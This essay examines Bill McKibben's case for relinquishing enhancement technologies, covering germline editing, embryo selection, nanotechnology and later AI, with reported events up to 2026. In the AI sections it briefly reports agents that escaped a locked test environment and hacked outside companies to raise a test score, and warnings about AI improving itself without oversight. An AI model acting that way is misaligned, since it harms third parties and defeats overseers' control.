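A society that refuses a technology early has to decide before it knows what harm the technology will do, a problem the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can still control a technology while it is new, but by the time they know its harms, too many of them depend on it. Nobody could yet collect evidence of the harm from enhancement when McKibben wrote, so he used imagined pianists and runners instead.

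McWilliams objected that all three refusals happened outside capitalism. He asked whether American companies would give up profits to do what was right, and thought McKibben had avoided the question. According to Kirkus, McKibben also cited the abolition of slavery. That example answers McWilliams better than any of the three main cases, because slavery made slaveholders rich in a market economy and people still ended it through politics, though in the United States it also took a war. But slavery is an institution, not a technology, and Chessa wondered why societies seem to resist reforms such as feminism more strongly than they resist new machines. Chessa suspected that the profit motive was the reason. If so, a technology would be harder to refuse than McKibben's comparison implies.

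The Amish example alone refutes the claim that no society ever refuses a technology. But McKibben's three cases don show how often refusal succeeds, because he picked cases where he thought it had worked. If societies had tried to refuse 300 technologies and succeeded with three, he could have written the same chapter. His examples also involve a single state or a small religious community, while a germline ban would have to hold in many countries at once, or wealthy parents could travel to a clinic abroad.

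### How much to relinquish

Joy's essay had started an argument about how much to give up, and by 2005 several transhumanists had answered it. Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, accepted relinquishment if it was fine-grained. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology group that Drexler co-founded, against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Other work on nanotechnology would continue. He argued that giving up whole fields would require something close to a totalitarian state, deprive sick people of cures, and push the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it.

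Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian branch of transhumanism, rejected relinquishment as both unworkable and wrong in his reply to Bill Joy, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He argued that some people would keep developing the technology anyway, while everyone else would go on suffering from diseases and ageing that it might have cured.

McKibben and Kurzweil were closer on method than their reputations suggest. Both opposed machines that replicate in the wild, and both would have let most of medical genetics continue. But Kurzweil wanted to give up only technologies that might escape human control, and McKibben thought that was too little.

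Transhumanists and others worried that a technology some people refused would pass to less careful people. In *Preserving a human future*, a largely sympathetic review, Martinovich (2003) warned that someone with "a shaky moral compass" might pursue whatever others refused. The New Atlantis, in a hostile review of four books on the posthuman future, describes the transhumanist argument that it is better to have a technology in the open because bans only force it underground.

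This is a serious objection to Joy. If a ban on engineered plagues stopped 99 laboratories out of 100, the last one could still cause the catastrophe he feared. The objection is weaker against McKibben, whose main fear was that enhancement would become normal. A few children would have illegal enhancements if a ban stopped 99 families out of 100, but most parents would feel little pressure to keep up with them. Those few children would be at greater risk, however, since illegal clinics would have good reason to hide their mistakes.

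### Lander's presumptive ban

Lander meant his ban on germline therapy as a presumption that society could later overturn, so that nobody would have to settle the question permanently. In the speech that The Nation reported, he called talk of improving human DNA "somewhat hubristic". He said that evolution had been working on the genome for 3.5 billion years, while scientists had been able to read it for about a year.

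Lander's proposal shifts the burden of persuasion to people who want to alter embryos. They have to win over a majority first, and an evenly split legislature keeps the ban in place. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had left it to objectors to find a reason against such changes when he asked a 1998 conference why people shouldn't make better human beings if they knew which genes to add. Under that approach, clinics can go ahead if the objectors fail or a legislature splits evenly.

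Lander also left the decision to society rather than to experts. According to The Nation, many scientists agreed with his caution because the technique was unsafe, but would have objected to a ban that the public controlled.

McKibben similarly appealed to caution in *Why environmentalists should be concerned*, calling germline change "an almost preposterous override of the precautionary principle", the rule against doing something until you know it is safe. He pointed out that genetically modified crops had gone from experiments to half the corn and soybean fields in North America in a decade.

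A provisional ban like the one Lander proposed suits questions of safety, because researchers can study animals and the results of somatic therapy while it is in force. It works badly for McKibben's deeper objection, because nobody can find out whether engineered people feel that their lives are their own until some of them grow up. Doctors had to go ahead with in vitro fertilisation before anyone could learn that children conceived that way were not psychologically damaged. If its defenders demanded that kind of evidence, the ban could last for ever. A legislature that adopted Lander's idea would need to say at the start what would justify repeal.

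### Allies and opponents

Salon's interviewer asked McKibben whether it bothered him that opponents of abortion were also fighting human cloning. He said he did not intend "to promote alliances with social conservatives", and named Judy Norsigian, a campaigner for women's health, and Tom Hayden, the 1960s student radical, as allies. He seems more open to such alliances in the book. Greenberg's 2004 *Harper's* essay, *After Nature*, quotes the book's enthusiasm for "weird coalitions" that put feminists beside pro-lifers and McKibben beside Fukuyama.

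On the left, the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns on human biotechnology, called the book prophetic. Brave, writing in The Nation, supported the book's argument but cringed at the sarcasm that its Chinese, Japanese and Amish examples would attract. He also thought McKibben should have said more about who profits, since patents on living things and corporate money in universities were already pushing the research towards commercial use.

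Conservatives liked the book more than McKibben might have expected. His page for the book includes praise from *The Weekly Standard*, a leading conservative magazine. Moore could hardly imagine having less in common with anyone than with McKibben, yet found himself saying "Amen" as he read. He complained that McKibben seldom distinguishes appropriate technologies from utopian ones. More fundamentally, he thought that people's loneliness and fear of death call for God, and that contentment with the present world would not cure them.

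The closest official version of McKibben's position came from the President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush set up in 2001 under Leon Kass, a physician turned philosopher. Fukuyama was a member. The Council's report *Beyond Therapy* (2003) discusses steroids, mood-altering drugs, extending life and choosing a child's sex. Greenberg noticed that Kass and McKibben had similar views. Both thought people need limits to live well, and both assumed for the sake of argument that the technology would work. But the Council mostly discussed techniques that were available or plausible, while McKibben relied on what Greenberg called "sci-fi scenarios".

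McKibben, Fukuyama and the Council also differed on politics and on where to draw a line. Greenberg faulted the Council for criticising consumer demand and then asking only for a public debate, while McKibben wanted a political movement. Fukuyama, in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), wanted regulators who could tell therapy from enhancement. The Council doubted that this distinction could settle moral questions. If doctors give growth hormone to a very short child because he is at a disadvantage, a child of average height can make the same claim. McKibben drew his line at changes to the germline, which partly avoids this problem because it does not depend on why a clinic makes the change.

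James Hughes, who ran the World Transhumanist Association, grouped opponents of human enhancement as "BioLuddites", with a left wing and a right wing. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he attributed resistance to enhancement to a Puritan anxiety about controlling the body. The "BioLuddite" label fits McKibben poorly because, as Brave pointed out, McKibben did not want to withdraw antibiotics or smash computers.

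Hughes was a progressive too, which complicates McKibben's hope of winning over the left. He wanted governments to issue vouchers for health care and enhancement, so that the poor could have what the rich bought. McKibben doubted that governments would ever provide the money, and wanted to keep the rich from buying enhancements at all. His doubt is reasonable for poor countries, but Hughes's vouchers are easier to imagine in a country with a national health service.

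## The forecasts of 2003 against the record to 2026

Hughes and McKibben were arguing over who would pay for enhancements that nobody could yet buy. McKibben thought the matter urgent because the technologies were approaching "with astonishing speed", in the words of his website. He got his sense of that speed mostly from people who were eager for the technologies to arrive. He did not make up their plans, but enthusiasts tend to expect technologies too soon, and a critic who relies on their forecasts will tend to do the same.

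### What the enthusiasts expected

Lee Silver forecast a genetically enhanced upper class for 2350, too far off for anyone alive now to check. Gregory Stock expected enhancement sooner. In *Redesigning Humans* (2002), he proposed giving embryos an extra, artificial chromosome that a laboratory could load with packages of genes.

The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Robot* (1999), expected machines about as clever as lizards by 2010, mice by 2020, monkeys by 2030 and people by 2040. Kurzweil thought a computer would pass for a human in conversation by 2029. Rodney Brooks, who ran the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, expected people to put more and more machinery into their bodies, until it was hard to say where the person stopped. The nanotechnologists mostly avoided firm dates, but they promised what Kirkus Reviews called "atom-sized servants able to synthesize anything".

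Several reviewers doubted the timing. Bazilchuk described the book's visions as "some real, some imagined". According to the summary in The Kurzweil Library's *My Son, the Robot* (2003), Slate's reviewer complained that McKibben "takes it for granted that we are at an inflection point of history". Brave was more convinced, writing in The Nation that nobody had yet crossed the germline "Rubicon" but that its banks were clearly in sight.

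McWilliams complained instead, in the Texas Observer, that McKibben was issuing yet another warning of ruin, after earlier ones about global warming and American population growth. The planet did warm, which weakens the complaint. But McKibben relied on climate scientists for that warning, and its accuracy is poor evidence that he was right to believe entrepreneurs and futurists about genes and robots.

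### Edited children

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The embryos had no disease. The father had HIV, but clinics could already keep a man from passing it on by washing his sperm. One twin had changes in both copies of the gene and the other in only one. Neither had exactly the natural mutation that protects people, so it is unclear whether the edits protected either of them.

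McKibben had feared that doctors would start with repair and drift into improvement. He Jiankui went straight to improvement, trying to give healthy embryos a resistance to HIV that most people lack. His experiment did not lead to the drift McKibben feared. Scientists condemned it almost unanimously, a court in Shenzhen sent He to prison for three years, and China then made implanting edited embryos a crime.

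Most other governments already opposed starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the policies of 106 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited it, five of them with some exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has used budget laws since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it.

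Eric Lander had proposed a presumptive ban in 2000. In 2019, after the twins were born, he and 17 colleagues, including one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, called in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium of perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself, provided it first gave notice and held a public debate. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

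By the end of 2025 the American company Preventive had raised about \$30 million to study embryo editing from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Another company, Manhattan Genomics, had similar plans. Both said they wanted to prevent disease.

All this is partly a win for relinquishment. He Jiankui's prison sentence seems to have discouraged imitators, and McKibben was right in 2003 that Seven Days readers still had time, because "this genie is not out of the bottle". But enhancement was also biologically difficult. A 2022 study of about three million people found nearly 4,000 genetic variants linked to how long people stay in school, which together accounted for only 12 to 16 percent of the differences. There is no small set of "smart genes" to install, and a clinic that tried to change hundreds of variants in one embryo would risk damage at every cut. Refusal was therefore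 easier, because countries were mostly refusing something that nobody could yet do well.

Somatic therapy, which McKibben always accepted, has done much better. British and American regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease in late 2023. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with an edit designed for his rare mutation. Each success makes it a little easier to do without germline repair, but does not help couples whose embryos would all be affected by a disease that has no somatic treatment.

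McKibben returned to the subject in *Falter* (2019), which presented artificial intelligence and germline engineering, alongside climate change, as threats to what he called the human game. He told The Intercept (2019) that he still drew the line at modifying embryos, and he repeated his old example of the adolescent who cannot tell love from "genetic engineering specs". He now called the prospect "not far-fetched at all".

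A review of *Falter* in The Christian Century went further, stating that gene editing will change the species in one or two generations because the changes are heritable. That is mistaken, since heredity alone does not make a gene more common. If 10,000 of the roughly 130 million babies born each year had edited genes, they would be one in 13,000. An edited gene spreads through a population only if its carriers have more children than other people do, or if parents keep paying clinics to add it.

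### Choosing among embryos

While governments watched for edited embryos, companies found a way to sell enhancement without gene editing. In *Environmental Thinker Bill McKibben Sounds Warning on Technology*, a 2019 interview in Scientific American, McKibben explained why he thought germline engineering had so little to offer. Embryo selection already let parents avoid genetic disease, he said, "but it doesn't let you improve your child".

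That was a fair description of most clinics at the time, but it no longer is. A polygenic score predicts a trait such as height by adding up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants, and a laboratory can compute one from a few cells of an embryo. In June 2025 the American company Nucleus Genomics began offering parents scores for their embryos that covered intelligence and height as well as diseases. Another company, Heliospect, had told prospective customers that selecting among their embryos could add more than six points to their child's IQ.

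How much parents can really gain depends on the number of embryos and the quality of the score. Roughly,

gain = *s* × √(*r*²/2) × *m*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the trait (15 points for IQ), *r*² is the share of the trait's variation that the score predicts, and *m* is how many standard deviations the best of the embryos should stand above their average. The division by two is there because brothers and sisters differ only about half as much, in variance, as unrelated people do.

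Suppose a score predicts 10 percent of the variation in IQ. With five embryos, *m* is about 1.16 and the parents can expect the top embryo to be about 3.9 points above the average of the five. With ten embryos, *m* rises to 1.54 and the gain to 5.2 points. Each further embryo adds less than the one before. The parents would need hundreds of millions of embryos to get the 20 points in Bailey's example.

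Even these figures are generous, because the top embryo may not implant and a score partly reflects the effect of growing up with educated parents, which the siblings would share anyway. Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated in 2019 that parents could expect a gain of about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres of height. In large families whose children had already grown up, they found that the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest.

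So McKibben's claim is out of date, but the gain is far too small to produce Silver's upper class. In one sense the claim will also always be true. A girl whose parents chose her for her score could not have had a lower score, because selection determines which child is born and does not improve any particular child.

The bigger problem is with where McKibben drew his line. He accepted selection against tragic diseases and thought society could keep it from becoming enhancement. Britain more or less does this by letting clinics test embryos only for listed serious conditions. The United States has no such rule, and American companies sell the scores. If the wrong in enhancement is that parents specify a child's talents, as much of *Enough* suggests, then parents who pick the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence out of ten are also specifying talents, though not very effectively.

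### Assemblers and gray goo

Semiconductor Digest's reviewer complained in 2003 that McKibben had ignored the scientists who dismissed molecular nanotechnology. The reviewer has been right so far. Engineers now routinely make computer chips with features a few nanometres across, and the COVID-19 vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna carry their genetic material in nanoscale particles of fat. Chemists have built molecules that act as motors, and won a Nobel Prize for them in 2016. But nobody has built an assembler that turns dirt into steak, or any artificial nanomachine that copies itself in the wild.

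Drexler himself lost interest in the gray goo scenario. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that a molecular factory would not need free-roaming replicators, which would be harder to build and less useful than machines fixed in place. Someone could still build such a replicator on purpose, but the kind of accident Joy described became much less plausible.

The nearest thing to gray goo that scientists now take seriously is a living organism, the "mirror" bacterium. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be made from the opposite-handed versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such a bacterium, so it could spread unchecked. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells themselves. The group recommended that nobody make a mirror bacterium unless compelling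 evidence showed it to be safe, and that research on mirror molecules for medicine should continue.

This is almost exactly the fine-grained relinquishment that Kurzweil had endorsed for nanotechnology. It also supports Joy's view that scientists should hold back before a dangerous technology exists. Scientists gave up little, since nobody was close to making a mirror bacterium or earning money from one.

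### Thinking machines

The forecasts about machines have held up much better. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people held five-minute text conversations with a human and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to adopt a persona. They took the machine for the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil's bet that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 involves a longer and harder version, but the date no longer looks far-fetched.

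According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), by June 2026 the AI company Anthropic was using its model Claude to write more than 80 percent of its code, and warned that AI might soon build its successors without meaningful human oversight. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September OpenAI's leaders were talking openly about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

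Moravec was wrong about the order in which machines would gain abilities. He expected robots to advance from the level of a lizard to that of a monkey and then a human, but machines learned to write essays and prove theorems before they could reliably tidy a kitchen. He had more reason than most to expect this, because he had pointed out in 1988 that it is easier to give a computer an adult's reasoning than a toddler's ability to move.

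The most advanced AI models need enormous data centres that are visible from the road. Joy had expected the dangerous technologies to need no large facilities, which would leave inspectors with nothing to inspect, and his mistake helps McKibben's case. A finished model is easy to copy, so Joy's worry about knowledge still applies once training is over. For now, though, it would be easier for a government to limit the training of AI than to find out what a fertility clinic had done to an embryo.

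### McKibben takes the argument to AI

*Enough* put genes first and machines second. By 2019 McKibben gave them about equal weight and still made the same argument about both. He told Scientific American that people had imagined all sorts of AI disasters, and "Maybe they're true, maybe they're not". He argued that even if AI worked as intended, it would replace human beings as "the measure of meaning in the world". That same summer, in *Why climate activist Bill McKibben is concerned about AI and genetic engineering* (Heim, 2019), he said that it all came down to human solidarity, which he also called love.

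The chatbots of 2023 made McKibben take the risk of an AI disaster more seriously, though he did not always describe it accurately. In his newsletter that year, he drew on the columnist Ezra Klein and wrote that ten percent of the people building these systems thought the systems might wipe out the human species. The survey behind Klein's column had asked experts how likely it was that people would lose control of AI, resulting in extinction or a similar disaster. The median answer was ten percent, which means the worry was much more widespread than McKibben reported.

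By 15 September 2026, McKibben was writing about politics. In *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation*, McKibben (2026) welcomed the AI industry's "cold feet", which he said had no precedent in forty years of the climate fight. He gave much of the credit to people who had opposed data centres in their towns over noise, water and land. He also cited a forecast that American data centres would burn an extra 15 billion cubic feet of natural gas a day by 2035, more than any country now uses except China, Russia, Iran and the United States. He urged Democrats to be bolder and thought Bernie Sanders had perhaps been "on to something" in calling for a moratorium.

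None of that depends on a theory of meaning, and a voter who hates the noise of a data centre can join in without one. Three weeks later, McKibben (2026) supplied one in *A human environmentalism*, describing AI's "attack, for lack of a better word, on meaning". He argued that people have been defined by their limitations and their struggles against them, and that AI's makers promise to remove the limitations. His example, which he called the most trivial he could think of, was that chatbots were producing imitation *New Yorker* cartoons with real cartoonists' signatures. He also turned down software that kept offering to write his letters because, although it would produce more of them, "more is not the point. The point is the doing."

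Moving McKibben's argument from genes to machines removes its worst weakness. A cartoonist whose work a chatbot imitates knows that her own jokes are hers. McKibben no longer has to show that something inside her has taken over her character, so the complaint about genetic determinism doesn't apply. He also doesn't have to explain why a chosen gene is worse than an unchosen one.

McKibben's argument is also weaker against chatbots than against genetic engineering, because a person who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it and write without it, while the engineered girl could not undo the changes to her genes. And if the value of an activity really lies in doing it, that value remains when a machine can do it too. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, yet people play more chess than ever. McKibben is a runner, and presumably he did not give up running because cars are faster.

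The cartoonists' complaint is partly about the threat to their income and audience. Jason Adam Katzenstein, whom McKibben quotes, said that the aim was to make cartoonists obsolete "because we cost money and take time". Remedies short of giving up AI include enforcing copyright, labelling machine-made work and paying artists.

Mathematics is a harder case for the optimist. McKibben quotes leading mathematicians who protested that AI was producing results without developing the understanding that the work used to build. People can keep drawing new cartoons about cats even if AI draws them too, but a theorem can be proved for the first time only once. A student can still enjoy working through a machine's proof, as chess players enjoy a game that computers play better, but she can't be the person who found it. If AI solves most of the interesting problems first, some people will lose a kind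 of achievement that mattered a great deal to them, whatever they choose to do themselves.

It is also harder for McKibben to argue that people would lose little by giving up AI. He could say that of germline engineering in 2019, because embryo selection and somatic therapy dealt with most genetic disease. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and has written that his father died of one that doctors learned to cure a few years later. His forecast may be as optimistic as Stock's, but if it is even partly right, a sick person has a strong reason to prefer a cure to the cartoonists' satisfaction. McKibben has not said which uses of AI he would keep, though he was much more precise about genes.

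Perhaps for this reason he no longer relies mainly on the argument about meaning. In 2003 he was willing to assume that everything would go safely, and he still objected. In October 2026 he began with pollution, lost jobs and the chance that AI would kill most people. He thought these dangers enough to justify pulling the plug "to the extent we still can", and turned to meaning only afterwards. He compared this last concern to the sadness beneath his fear about the climate. Common Dreams reposted the essay as *We Need a Human Environmentalism to Fight AI's Assault on Meaning* (McKibben, 2026), with a description that gave two options: technology could be set in service to humanity, or put "in a box and contained, if that is still possible".

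### The companies ask to slow down

McKibben's opponents used to tell him that the people building a technology would never agree to hold it back. An early attempt to hold back AI seemed to prove them right. In March 2023 thousands of people, including Elon Musk, asked in an open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. No leading company stopped, and Musk founded a new AI company that year.

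In 2026 the requests to pause or slow AI development came from inside the AI companies. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and Axios reported that it was the first leading lab to do so. In late July more than 1,200 employees of the big labs asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By early September, after the hacking incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic had temporarily paused some training; Nolan (2026) compares the two pauses in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Then Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance of AI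 killing everyone within a decade above ten percent.

On 12 September Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that safety work could not keep up unless the companies improved their models more slowly, and added that "Progress will still seem fast". Over the next nine hours, Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

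Others refused to join. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that each company already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wanted no new laws because he thought market forces were enough. Zuckerberg's argument works for harms that a company would have to pay for, but not for a disaster big enough to bankrupt the company many times over, or for a risk that each lab runs only because its rivals do. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposal was just a bid to have regulation written in their favour.

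Anthropic partly met the challenge. On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The same day, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with principles for legislation. One is that outside evaluators should have the same access to the labs as an employee. Another, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

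This falls far short of stopping or pausing AI development, which Amodei calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead their Chinese rivals, so an eight-month lead would allow a slowdown of at most eight months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accepts that the lead is short but would pause AI research as soon as possible. He thinks that making very advanced AI safe will take many years, so a slowdown that fits inside the lead will be too short. He would use the pause to negotiate with China and, if that failed, resume as slowly as the competition allowed.
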